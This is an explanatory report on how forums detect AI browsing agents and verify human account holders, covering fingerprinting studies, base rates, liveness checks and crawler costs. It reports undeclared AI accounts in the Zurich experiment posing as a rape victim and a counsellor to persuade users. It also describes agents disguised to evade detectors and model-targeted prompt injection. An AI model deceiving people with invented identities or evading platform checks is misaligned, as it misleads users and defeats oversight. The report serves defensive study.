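Agents on a user's own computer are harder to tell apart. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome produced identical browser fingerprints on the same Mac. Fayolle and colleagues had more success, with 93% accuracy from browser traits alone and 99.3% from all the layers together. Their people and local agents used the same two Linux computers, so the hardware couldn't reveal which was which. This suggests that an agent can leave traces in a browser even on its user's own machine. But the people were the researchers themselves, so the result doesn't establish how often a detector would mistake the public's far more varied browsers for agents.

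### Typing, scrolling and pointing

As the agent scrolls through the thread and fills in the reply box, a script can time the resulting events to the millisecond. FP-Agent, released by Wang and colleagues in May 2026, is the most detailed study of these events.

The researchers gave each visitor to their mock website a private copy at a random address, so they knew which agent or person was behind each session. The seven agents were Atlas, ChatGPT's agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Meta's Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each ran 1,000 trials, split evenly among the flight, shopping and forum tasks. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, which gave 546 human sessions. The script recorded 418 features of each browser and 50 of each visitor's behaviour. The researchers trained classifiers on 80% of the sessions and tested them on the rest.

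The classifiers were scored by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. For Comet, precision is the share of sessions labelled "Comet" that really are Comet's, and recall is the share of Comet's sessions that get that label. With browser features alone, the average F1 across the seven agents and the students was 0.82. With behavioural features alone it was 0.9994, and with both sets of features the classifier made no mistakes.

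Many of the differences between student and agent behaviour are large. Students left an average of 120 milliseconds between keystrokes, with a lot of variation, and held each key down for about 97 milliseconds. The agents that typed left between 0.6 and 9.5 milliseconds between keystrokes. Atlas, Comet and ChatGPT's agent pasted their text, and Claude filled in fields directly unless told to type. An agent's 300-character reply could appear in the forum's reply box within seconds or all at once, while a student would need more than half a minute to type it. Agents also scrolled in jumps, and none of the seven moved the pointer across the page, so it appeared on each button at the moment of the click.

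The agents also behaved differently from one another. Skyvern typed text, deleted it and typed it again. Manus pressed delete before it filled in a field. ChatGPT's agent scrolled further and for longer than the students. Skyvern and Manus often jumped straight to the part of the page they needed, which suggests that they read the page's code. Claude, Comet and others moved down in short steps, as agents that work from screenshots do.

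Wang and colleagues also switched on Cloudflare's two free controls for AI bots and sent the same agents to the site. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, whereas FP-Agent recognised all seven. The comparison favours FP-Agent, which had been trained on these agents, while the free controls mainly target crawlers and assistants that identify themselves. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it by its declared identity. The test did not cover Cloudflare's paid products, but a small forum that relies on the free controls should expect most browsing agents to get through.

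When the researchers trained FP-Agent on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, its behavioural score dropped to between 0.63 and 0.80, because tasks such as booking a flight and writing a forum post involve different actions. Adding browser features raised the score to between 0.93 and 0.97, but those features partly describe the three laboratory computers, which would never visit a real site. FP-Agent can identify only agents it was trained on, and all its human examples come from students at one university.

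The detector also needs time. Its score levelled off after about a minute when it used all the features, and after about three minutes when it used behaviour alone. Most of the agents had finished by then. Behaviour is therefore more useful for checking who is posting than for stopping agents from reading, since an agent that reads the brake thread and leaves may scroll twice and never press a key.

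### Where the studies agree

Kang and colleagues ran six agents 30 times each through seven pages designed to bring out differences. On one page, a button appeared only when the pointer rested on a panel, and only two agents, AutoGen and Browser Use, clicked it. Thirty people completed the same pages, and three conventional crawlers visited the site. A classifier identified the visitor correctly 86% of the time from the timing of requests, 82% from headers, 77% from TLS traits and 100% from behaviour. It did much worse early in a visit, with an F1 only a little above 0.6 after three requests, even when it used all the features.

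On these pages, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT moved the pointer between clicks and typed one character at a time, which conflicts with FP-Agent's result. Kang and colleagues used newer models, and their Claude was a computer-use agent instead of the Chrome extension, which may explain the difference. A forum that identified agents by their lack of pointer movement would have missed all three.

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors built to tell people from conventional bots also catch AI agents. They trained four such detectors and ran them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude drove Chrome. Three classified between 30% and 39% of the agent sessions as human. The fourth caught them all, but relied on signals that the researchers consider brittle. When retrained with a third category for agents, the detectors identified every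 agent session. The signals that revealed the agent came from the automation tool that passed Claude's clicks to the browser, and had little to do with how a language model reasons. A detector trained on one tool may therefore miss agents that use another.

| Study | Agents | People | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Seven, 1,000 trials each | 56 students, 546 sessions | No mistakes, with browser and behavioural features |
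| Fayolle and colleagues | Six, some in several versions | The researchers, on two computers | 99.3% accuracy, without using behaviour |
| Kang and colleagues | Six, 30 runs each | 30 people, on a researcher's laptop | 100% accuracy, from behaviour alone |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Claude with one automation tool, 1,025 sessions | Recordings of over 14,000 people's CAPTCHA sessions | Every agent found, from behaviour |

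In all four studies, researchers could tell agents from people under laboratory conditions. In the three that examined the connection or the browser, they also concluded that a single layer of technical traits is not enough to identify agents, especially those running on a user's own computer. Behaviour was the strongest evidence where it was measured.

The human data are the weak part of all four studies. Kang and colleagues protected participants' privacy by having everyone use a researcher's laptop, which kept their own network details out of the logs. As a result, the connection traits recorded for people were partly those of the laptop. When the researchers removed the features most likely to identify the machine, the TLS score for recognising people fell from 0.97 to 0.84, though behaviour still separated everyone. In Choudhary and colleagues' study, people solved visual puzzles with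 a mouse, while agents filled in forms and read Wikipedia. Detection still worked when the researchers repeated the tests without the features most closely tied to the task.

A fifth study shows how closely a fingerprint depends on the software around the model. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a site that already knows its visitor is an agent can identify which of 14 language models is driving it. On Wikipedia and Amazon tasks, a classifier using the sequence and timing of actions reached an F1 of up to 0.96 for individual models. The classifier did little better than chance when the models ran through different browser-control software. Training on both kinds of software brought average F1 back to between 0.74 and 0.81. A platform that buys or builds a detector therefore has to keep collecting new examples as agent developers update their products.

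### How many flags would be right

Choudhary and colleagues found that one detector caught every agent by flagging every visitor. Because their test set held equal numbers of people, bots and agents, a third of the detector's flags were correct. On a real forum, where agents may be a small minority of visitors, almost all of its flags would be wrong. The reliability of a flag depends on both the detector's accuracy and the base rate, which is the share of all sessions that come from agents.

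Suppose a better detector catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. The second figure is realistic, since Choudhary and colleagues' three-way detectors misclassified between 0.7% and 1.5% of human sessions, always as conventional bots. Over a million sessions, the result would be:

| | 2% of sessions are agents' | 0.2% of sessions are agents' |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 20,000 | 2,000 |
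| Agent sessions flagged | 19,000 | 1,900 |
| Human sessions | 980,000 | 998,000 |
| Human sessions flagged | 9,800 | 9,980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 66% | 16% |

The detector is the same in both columns. If r is the share of agents it catches, f the share of people it wrongly flags and p the base rate, then:

share of flags that are right = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

When agents account for a small share of sessions, a detector will flag many more people than agents, even if it catches every agent. If the share is 0.2% and the platform suspends every account it flags, it will suspend about five people for each agent.

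For 95% of its flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one person in 1,000 at the higher base rate, and one in 10,000 at the lower. None of the four studies could establish a rate that low. A detector that makes no mistakes on n human sessions could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as 3/n. For Kang and colleagues' 30 people, that limit is about 10%. For the roughly 109 human sessions in FP-Agent's test set, it is nearly 3%, and perhaps higher because several sessions came from the same student. Supporting a claim of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 sessions without an error.

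Platforms can make a detector's flags more reliable by using it where agents are more common. If half the new accounts that post links in their first hour are agents, 99% of the same detector's flags on those accounts are correct. When agents account for only 0.2% of sessions, requiring a second check to flag the session too raises the share of correct flags from 16% to about 95%, provided the two checks make their mistakes independently. Often, though, they make the same mistakes. Someone who dictates forum posts will trigger the same alarm on every visit, so looking for a pattern across an account's history doesn't remove this kind of error.

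A site also doesn't need the same certainty for every response. A flag that is right 16% of the time might justify slowing down a session's posts or asking for a human check, but it can't justify a ban. Even the human check would interrupt nearly 10,000 people to catch 1,900 agents.

### When agents look more human

Most of these scores are for agents that make no effort to hide. Wang and colleagues saw no sign that the seven agents they tested actively evade detection, but they expect agents to become more human-like and some of the detection signals to weaken.

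Some of the agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested have "stealth" modes, which often made them easier to detect because the altered settings contradicted one another or the traffic came from addresses that already had a bad reputation. Choudhary and colleagues tried four increasingly elaborate ways of making their agents more human-like, and their detector still caught all 1,274 of the disguised sessions. But all of those sessions used the same automation tool, so its traces were always available to the detector.

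*Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) reports that released detectors accepted agents that were more thoroughly disguised as human, although the timing between actions remained a useful signal.

Retraining can sometimes restore a detector's performance after agents disguise their timing. When Lugoloobi and colleagues disturbed the timing of their agents' actions, the scores for identifying the model fell sharply. After they retrained the classifier on disturbed sessions, it regained most of what it had lost by relying more on what the agents did than on when they did it. A platform can do the same only if it can get labelled examples of disguised agents, which their operators are unlikely to supply.

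The laboratory figures are therefore probably most accurate for the people forum moderators worry about least. Someone who asks Comet to post a question about brakes uses the product unmodified and is easy to detect. A spammer with a financial reason to look human may disguise an agent. If disguise cut the share of agents caught from 95% to 50%, and 0.2% of sessions were agents', only 9% of flags would be right, and the detector would still wrongly flag just as many humans.

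### What fingerprinting costs people

To fingerprint agents, a site has to fingerprint every visitor, because it doesn't know in advance which ones are agents. The traits it collects can also identify individuals. Deleting cookies doesn't stop browser fingerprinting, which doesn't depend on storing anything on the visitor's device. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) cites a measurement in which researchers classed 8% of the 100,000 most popular websites as carrying out high-severity fingerprinting. The true share may be higher. Another study the paper cites found that automated surveys miss up to 45% of the fingerprinting sites that real users encounter, partly because bot detection blocks the survey software.

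Behaviour also identifies people. Kang and colleagues describe earlier research by Crichton and others on more than 150,000 users over two years, which found that a user lost between 78% and 85% of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of a new browsing session. People's habits changed only slowly over months. FP-Agent needs about a minute to reach its best performance, so a forum that records enough to recognise an agent may also record enough to recognise a member who has opened a second account to ask about a medical condition.

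Collecting less would reduce this risk. Choudhary and colleagues found that two behavioural measurements were enough to catch every agent in their tests, and five were enough to separate agents, bots and people almost perfectly. A site could keep a handful of numbers for each session, delete the raw recording when the visit ends and refuse to share either with other sites. A company that protects thousands of sites can more easily follow people between them, so its promises about keeping and sharing data matter more than a single forum's.

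Lugoloobi and colleagues warn of a further risk to people who use agents. A malicious site that works out which model is visiting could show that model, and no other visitor, a prompt injection known to work against it. Their method of identifying models runs in an ordinary page script, and the agent would have no direct sign of it.

Fingerprinting could also misclassify people who use assistive software as agents. FP-Agent's most important behavioural feature was whether the visitor pasted text, followed by the range of curves in the pointer's path. Someone who dictates a reply may enter a whole sentence at once. A blind person using a screen reader may navigate by keyboard and never touch the pointer, and a person with a tremor may use software that sends clicks straight to their target. Other people's password managers and autofill also fill in forms at once, but most of these users move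 a mouse, which gives a detector some evidence that they are human.

How often detectors mistake people who use assistive software for agents is unknown. Wang and colleagues tested undergraduates and did not report whether any used such software. Choudhary and colleagues' human data consist entirely of mouse sessions, which excludes anyone who navigates by keyboard. A detector with an overall error rate of 1% could have a much higher rate for this group. If 0.5% of a forum's members use assistive software, a detector could flag all of them and about one in 200 of the other members, and its overall error rate would still be about 1%.

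Fayolle and colleagues note that earlier researchers raised privacy and accessibility concerns about CAPTCHAs that judge visitors by behaviour. A background detector could be worse in one respect, because a member whose posts silently stop appearing may never find out why, whereas a person who fails a visible test at least knows it. Before a forum acts on a detector's flags, it should test the detector with members who use screen readers, dictation and other aids. It should also tell anyone it restricts and give them a way to reach a moderator that doesn't pass through the same detector.

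## Checking whether a person runs an account

A platform may have months of evidence about an account, while a detector that monitors a single visit has only a minute or two. The platform can also ask the account holder to prove that a person is present.

### What an account's history shows

Reddit checks signals as soon as someone creates an account, then uses language models to look for coordinated behaviour among the accounts that get through, according to *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (Hutchinson, 2026).

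Posting rhythm is the simplest evidence, and Biometric Update gives posting speed as an example of what may lead Reddit to ask for verification. People sleep, and they need time to read a thread before they answer it. An account that replies within seconds at all hours probably isn't one person typing, so the cyclist's road-closure agent would stand out within days, though an agent that posts once a day wouldn't. Accounts run by people can also look automated, since a shop's staff may share one account across shifts, and anyone with a scheduling tool can post at exactly 9:00 every morning.

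Links between accounts are usually stronger evidence. Someone who runs 50 accounts to promote a bicycle lamp may open them all from one network and have them upvote the same review within a minute. Either pattern alone is weak evidence, but 50 strangers seldom show both. In June, PPC Land (2026) reported that Reddit revokes nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day. Links can also mislead, since students in one hall of residence share a network, and members of a cycling club may quickly upvote another member's post after somebody mentions it in the club's chat.

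Readers can report signs that software misses, such as an account whose owner claims to be a nurse one day and a lawyer a few days later. Reddit plans to treat comments that call someone a bot as a signal. PPC Land (2026) warns that people could use such accusations to trigger verification demands against users whose opinions they dislike. Readers can also see less of an account's activity now that Reddit lets users hide their posting history, and moderators said in January 2025 that bot farms were exploiting this. Reddit's own systems can still examine hidden posts. One moderator suggested letting only accounts more than a year old hide their history. This would make bot farms more expensive to run, but it would also expose new members who have good reason to avoid being followed from forum to forum.

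The text of an account's posts is, by itself, weak evidence of whether a person runs it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which people consistently struggled to tell AI-written text from human text. Even a perfect text detector wouldn't show who runs an account, because a member who asks a chatbot to tidy up their English still runs their own account, and an agent can post words that its operator dictated. Reddit lets people use AI to write, so proof that a model wrote a comment wouldn't show a breach of the sitewide rules.

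### The University of Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran undeclared AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The forum forbids undisclosed AI content.

The researchers compared three kinds of AI comment. The first came from a model with no special information, and the second from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The third came from a model that received guesses about the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model made from the person's posting history. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, the system wrote 16 candidate replies for each thread and another model chose the winner. A researcher read each comment before it was posted.

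The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. The researchers' draft gives success rates of 18% for the personalised comments and 17% for the generic ones, against about 3% for people. But 137 deltas from 1,783 comments is less than 8%, which is lower than the reported rate for any of the three versions, so the draft must have left many comments out of its rates.

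The draft also reported that users "never raised concerns" about AI, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, said neither the company nor the moderators had known about the experiment.

Reddit's defences did catch most of the accounts, though. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the researchers started with 34 accounts and lost 21 of them within two weeks to shadow bans, which hide an account's posts from everyone else. Nobody realised at that point that the accounts belonged together or that an experiment was under way. The other 13 carried on for months, averaging 10 to 15 posts a day in a forum that received about 7,000.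 That average must cover all 13 accounts together, since the whole experiment produced 1,783 comments in about four months. Each account therefore posted roughly one comment a day, and posting rhythm would not have exposed them.

Many of the comments contained lies that readers could not check. Accounts posed as a male rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. In 43% of them the account claimed an identity for itself, and 65% appealed to personal experience. The comments also had similarities that are hard to notice when reading them one at a time. Half were between 200 and 256 words long, and as a group they cited outside sources more heavily than human members' counter-arguments did. An analyst who already has the list of accounts can easily find such patterns.

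A human check would probably not have stopped the experiment. The researchers read every comment, and one of them could have unlocked a phone or recorded a selfie video for any account. Only a check that limits how many accounts one person can hold would have hindered them.

Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that the topic's importance justified it. The university warned the project's leader, and the team decided not to publish.

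### Mass removals

Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day on average, often before any user sees their posts. PPC Land stresses that this is a long-standing rate, not a new crackdown. The figure doesn't measure how many of those accounts belonged to people or how many bots remain. If 1% of the removals were mistakes, about a thousand people a day would be losing accounts. Most would probably lose little, because an account removed before anyone has seen its posts is likely to be new, but someone who wrongly lost a ten-year-old account would lose far more.

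In February 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a stricter approach. He wrote that "if a human is not tapping on the screen," X would probably suspend the account and every account associated with it, even if the operator was only experimenting. Social Media Today reports that Bier also said X wanted to support legitimate agents but needed time to do so properly, and that he advised developers to wait or use the official interface. Taken literally, the announcement covers scheduled posts and replies that a disabled user dictates. X presumably doesn't mean to include those, but Bier didn't explain how it would distinguish them from automated activity. Suspending associated accounts is an effective deterrent because operators can't risk a spare account without also risking their main one. It could also punish the wrong people, for example if an employee's experiment got the employer's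 account suspended.

Montti (2026) reports in *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* that X spent 24 hours in July 2026 posting live updates on a campaign against chatbot spam. Without an error rate, outsiders following such updates can't tell how many of the accounts caught belong to people. Some people paste chatbot text into their own replies, and a sweep aimed at chatbot replies could easily catch them.

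Digg, a smaller site, failed to keep out automated accounts. Kevin Rose, who founded the link-sharing site in 2004, bought it back with Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian and opened a new version to the public on January 14, 2026. Spammers arrived almost at once because links from Digg still counted toward rankings in Google's search results. According to Chowdhry, in *Digg*, the company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but automated accounts kept manipulating posts, comments and votes. Digg ranked links by votes, so readers had little reason to visit once they couldn't trust the votes. The company closed the site two months after opening it and cut much of its staff.

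The explanation comes from Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, and a company may prefer to blame its failure on bots rather than on a lack of interest. Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* also mentions a struggle to gain traction. The two problems probably made each other worse. A new site has few genuine members to outvote the bots, and those members leave as the bots take over. Reddit, with 121 million daily users, can withstand a number of fake accounts that would overwhelm a site in its first week.

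### What each human check proves

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that most people can solve and most software, in theory, can't. Passing one shows only that the visitor can do the task. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer reported in 2024 that image-recognition software solved every picture grid it received from reCAPTCHA v2, Google's widely used test. The models that drive browsing agents have since become much better at reading images, so a platform should assume that a capable agent can pass most picture puzzles unless its developer has trained it to stop and ask the user. CAPTCHAs still deter simple scripts. Some newer ones judge visitors by their behaviour, which gives them the same weaknesses as the behavioural detectors that sites run in the background.

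A passkey is a secret key that replaces a password. It is stored on a phone, a computer or a small security device, and the owner unlocks it with a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. Face ID and Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint readers, check the match on the device, so the platform never receives the owner's biometric data. Huffman describes the result as "a human probably did something." It isn't certain, because password managers are software and can hold passkeys too. A passkey also doesn't show how many accounts one person controls, so one Zurich researcher could have confirmed all 13 accounts with a single phone.

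Rijo (2026), in *Explaining liveness detection*, defines liveness checks as techniques for deciding whether a face, finger or voice belongs to someone physically present, as opposed to a photograph of them. X introduced one on October 8, 2026. When its systems flag an account as a possible bot, they ask the user for a selfie video or a Face ID or Touch ID confirmation, Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X adds liveness check to counter bots*. X also plans to let users wave a hand at the camera, which would be less intrusive but even less useful than a face for detecting that one person is confirming a hundred accounts. Any liveness test can accept a fake or refuse a real person, and making it stricter against fakes will usually cause it to refuse more real people.

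A liveness check can also compare the person with an earlier record. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* explains that the company converts a video selfie into numbers, compares them with numbers from the user's profile photos and deletes them afterwards. This helps someone recover a stolen account, but only if their profile photos show their face.

Since July 2026, Facebook has offered a badge to users who pass a selfie check. *Meta launches new Facebook Verified badge for actual, real humans* (Smith, 2026) describes it as a response to scammers who use generative AI. In *Meta’s new “Facebook Verified” badge*, Babbs and Stewardson (2026), writing for the British campaign group Clean Up the Internet, welcome that it is free but think it falls short of what users should get. They want Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, to set standards for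 how robust such schemes must be. Nobody loses an account by declining a voluntary badge, which is an advantage over checks on accounts already under suspicion. If most people had the badge, though, readers might start to distrust everyone without one.

None of these checks shows who writes the posts. The bicycle owner could record a selfie video and then let an agent post from the account. People also buy accounts that someone else has verified, so the gaming platform FACEIT makes suspicious players repeat their face scan, according to its *Verification Selfie Recheck FAQ*. Repeating the scan makes it harder to sell a verified account, but the original owner can still let software run the account after each scan.

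World ID also lets a website limit how many accounts each person has. Tools for Humanity, the company behind it, enrols people by scanning their irises with a device called the Orb. An enrolled person can then show a website that they are a distinct individual without giving a name. Huffman called this the kind of solution the internet needs. If Reddit had required one World ID per account, the Zurich team would have needed 13 willing people for its 13 surviving accounts. That would be a bigger obstacle for a small research group than for a company that could pay strangers for the use of their credentials. The platform also has to trust the enrolment process, and the system excludes anyone who lives far from an Orb or doesn't want an eye scan.

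Government ID ties an account to a legal person, although people can borrow or steal documents. It is the best of these checks for finding whoever is responsible for an agent, which also makes it the worst for someone who needs to stay anonymous. Huffman called ID services the least secure, least private and least preferred option, and said Reddit would use them only where the law requires it, as in the UK and Australia. Help Net Security reports that Reddit wants a third party to do any checking, so that Reddit never learns who the user is and the third party never learns the username.

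Anonymous personhood credentials, which Adler, Hitzig, Jain and others proposed in 2024, would limit the number of accounts per person while offering stronger privacy. An issuer, perhaps a government office, would confirm that an applicant is a person who doesn't already have a credential and give them one. The holder would use a cryptographic proof to show each website that they have a valid credential. The site would receive a pseudonym that is always the same for that person on that site but different on every other site. It could therefore allow only one account per person, and neither it nor the issuer could track anyone across the web.

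People could still lend or sell personhood credentials, and an agent could use one with its owner's help. The credentials would also make wrongful bans harder to escape. At present, someone a forum wrongly bans can open another account. With a personhood credential, the forum would recognise the person and refuse them for good, so a platform that adopts these credentials needs a much better appeals process than most have now.

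### Matching the response to the evidence

Platforms can take measures other than removing an account, and several of these harm a wrongly suspected person much less.

| Response | When it fits | Cost if the account belongs to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Label it as automated | The operator declares the agent, or the evidence of automation is strong and the agent does no harm | Readers take a person's words for a machine's |
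| Limit how often it can post, vote or add links | The evidence is weak, or the account is new | The person waits |
| Ask for a human check | The signs of automation are fairly strong, and the rules require a person | The person loses a minute or two, and some people can't complete it |
| Restrict it to reading | The account fails or ignores the check while it is doing harm | The person can't take part until someone reviews the case |
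| Remove it | There is good evidence of spam, fraud, vote manipulation or a network of fake accounts | The person loses their posts, contacts and reputation |
| Allow an appeal | After any label, restriction or removal that the user disputes | The person spends time getting the account back |

A platform does not have to follow the list in order. It can remove 50 linked accounts that upvote the same lamp as soon as it finds them, because a selfie from their operator would not change that decision. It should never ask the cyclist's labelled bot for a human check, because the operator has already said it is a bot. Human checks suit unclear cases, such as a member of six years who suddenly starts replying to 200 threads a day. If the member passes, the platform should stop asking for a while. Otherwise, someone who dictates every post may have to prove they are human every day.

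Shadow bans fit badly into any graded system, because the user doesn't know there is anything to appeal. They can still be useful, because a spammer may keep posting to nobody instead of opening a new account. A reasonable compromise is to hide a suspicious new account's posts for a few days, then either restore them or tell the user they are hidden.

### Appeals and wrongful bans

X users have complained that the platform wrongly restricts accounts and mishandles appeals. In May 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) collected reports from long-standing users who couldn't post or reply because X's software had flagged their requests as automated. Another PiunikaWeb report describes suspended users, some of whom had barely posted, who received denials within seconds of appealing. Almost certainly, no one read those appeals before X denied them. X's messages cited offences such as "indiscriminate following"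 without identifying what the account had done. A Reddit user said that Instagram wrongly classed her account as automated and didn't restore it after she submitted video recordings of herself. These complaints don't show how common wrongful bans are, and some of the people complaining may have broken the rules.

Companies handle failed checks differently. If Meta's software can't match a selfie, the company may send it to a human reviewer, and it also offers human review to users who refuse facial recognition. Google makes people who fail its selfie video twice wait 30 days before trying again, according to its *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services*. That wait is tolerable for an optional feature but would be harsh for someone locked out of an account that holds their work. In the European Union, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act forbids all but small platforms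 from relying solely on automation to decide complaints about suspensions.

Platforms have a fair reason to keep some of their reasoning secret. FACEIT won't publish what makes an account suspicious, because cheats would adjust to it. But a platform can show a user the posts, votes or dates at issue without revealing how its detector weighs them. Someone accused of mass following could then explain that they had just imported their contacts. The person who reviews the appeal should also look at evidence the detector didn't use, since running the same software again will usually produce the same result.

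### Weighing the checks against doing nothing

Anonymity matters a lot on a forum where people discuss illness, debt or an employer. Huffman argues that pseudonyms make people more honest and more willing to take part, and several Reddit users said they would leave if the site required ID. His argument is probably right, though he has a commercial interest in it because Reddit sells advertisers access to candid conversations. A selfie check that discards the video threatens anonymity less than a document check, but users have to trust the platform to delete the video.

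Checks also exclude some people more than others. Google's selfie video requires a mobile device with a camera. The user has to move their face as instructed and bring it back to the centre, which may be difficult for someone who can't see the screen. Assistive software can also trigger a detector, so people who rely on it may face more checks and have more trouble passing them. Platforms should offer at least two kinds of check and a person users can write to.

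The Zurich figures may exaggerate how much hidden bots would change people's politics if platforms did nothing. r/changemyview attracts people who are willing to change their minds, and a delta records only their immediate reaction. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a chatbot quietly argued against users' opinions on universal basic income for eight weeks, when it could do so without arousing suspicion. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. That chatbot rarely had a natural opening, however, and it wasn't posing as a rape survivor in a public argument, as a Zurich bot did. The result therefore doesn't rule out larger effects on a forum.

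There is better evidence of damage to trust. Logan MacGregor, a moderator of r/changemyview, told Ho that the forum had been "a safe human place" and that the experiment left him feeling violated. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether the forum could serve its purpose if members no longer believed they were talking to people. Digg's members had even less to rely on, because the bots controlled what appeared on the front page.

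Most forums can justify slowing down new accounts, looking for linked ones and occasionally asking for a passkey or a liveness check. Collecting every member's ID isn't justified, because it would burden everyone and an agent could still write the posts. Stricter proof of a unique person makes more sense where each extra account brings its owner money or votes, as with referral bonuses and public polls. The hobby forum could start by holding a new member's first few posts until a moderator has read them.

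## Managing the cost of agent traffic on community-run sites

Most crawlers and many agents only read, so holding new members' posts for a moderator doesn't affect them. On a site run by volunteers or funded by donors, someone still has to pay for the server that handles their requests.

### Why a crawler's visit costs more than a reader's

To build a forum page, the server finds the thread in a database, fetches every post and puts the page together. It then stores a copy temporarily in a cache to send to later visitors. Large sites put caches close to their readers. Wikimedia, the non-profit foundation that hosts Wikipedia, has two main data centres and five caching centres, according to Petrillo and Müller's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*.

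People tend to read the same things at the same time. When a manufacturer recalls a brake, hundreds of members open the same thread, and the server can build the page once and send everyone the cached copy. A crawler works through the whole archive, including old threads, and few of those pages are in the cache, so the server has to build most of them on request.

Suppose the forum pays $0.01 to serve a thousand cached pages and $0.50 to serve a thousand pages built on request. These prices and the shares below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

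| Per thousand requests | People | Crawler |
|---|---|---|
| Pages from the cache | 900 | 200 |
| Pages built afresh | 100 | 800 |
| Cost of cached pages | $0.009 | $0.002 |
| Cost of built pages | $0.05 | $0.40 |
| Total | $0.059 | $0.402 |

Each crawler request costs nearly seven times as much as a request from a person. If people make a million requests in a month and the crawler makes half a million, the crawler accounts for a third of the traffic and 77% of the $260 bill.

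For a small forum, server capacity may matter more than money. If the server can build 20 pages a second and a crawler requests 20 uncached pages a second, members who open an older thread have to wait.

### Measurements from Wikimedia and others

In October 2026, Wikimedia reported that agents operated by OpenAI had sent millions of automated requests to its projects. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, adds that the agents crawled millions of pages and ran hundreds of thousands of data queries, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The outage hit the Wikidata Query Service, which researchers and programmers use to query Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database of facts. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), the outage lasted nearly four days, and half of all outside requests timed out at its peak.

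Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), an entry in the foundation's public bug tracker, describes how scrapers overloaded the database until it began rejecting requests, including updates from Wikimedia's own software. The data went stale, which triggered an automatic safeguard that slowed requests to Wikidata. On Friday, the engineers set rate limits based on a sample of one in every 128 web requests, but the outage continued through the weekend. On Monday, they read the service's own logs and found a scraper that the sample had missed. One plausible reason is that relatively few queries can overload a database if each requires a lot of computation. A thousand such queries would appear only about eight times in the sample, too few to notice among ordinary page views.

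The engineers blamed aggressive scrapers without naming OpenAI, and Wikimedia has not established that OpenAI's agents were the scraper its sample missed. The service was also fragile because, as Novaknown points out, it runs on database software that its developers abandoned in 2018. The outage shows that automated queries can disrupt a weak shared service, but not how much of the damage OpenAI caused.

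Museums, libraries and archives have fewer engineers. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025) describes reports, starting in late 2024, that bots apparently gathering training data had strained and sometimes broken online collections.

The best-known figures come from *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025). Bots made about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic, the requests that reach the core data centres. These figures imply that a bot's page view was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to reach a core data centre, though the two percentages may not count quite the same requests.

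Mueller and colleagues also found that the bandwidth Wikimedia uses for images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of scrapers. People sometimes misquote this as growth in all its traffic. Scrapers had already used up part of the spare capacity when Jimmy Carter died in December 2024 and many readers played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Some of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users.

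### Copying a site or answering one question

A bulk crawler copies pages in case its owner needs them later. When a bicycle's owner asks an agent about the brake thread, the agent's fetch may only replace a visit that person would have made, at about the same cost to the forum. But an agent can also open 40 old threads to answer a question when its owner would have opened three. At the invented prices above, 40 freshly built pages cost two cents, so ten thousand such questions a month would cost $200, nearly as much as the crawler.

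Wikimedia's figures can't separate these cases. Its engineers noticed the bots because most of the expensive traffic did not run the pages' JavaScript, as a browser would. This test would count a browsing agent in an ordinary copy of Chrome as a person, because Chrome runs the JavaScript. It would count a simple program that fetches one page for one user as a bot, along with the crawlers that copy everything. *MediaWiki Product Insights/Responsible Reuse* attributes most of the growth to bots that collect training data. This is plausible given the volumes, but a server log doesn't record what happens to a page afterwards.

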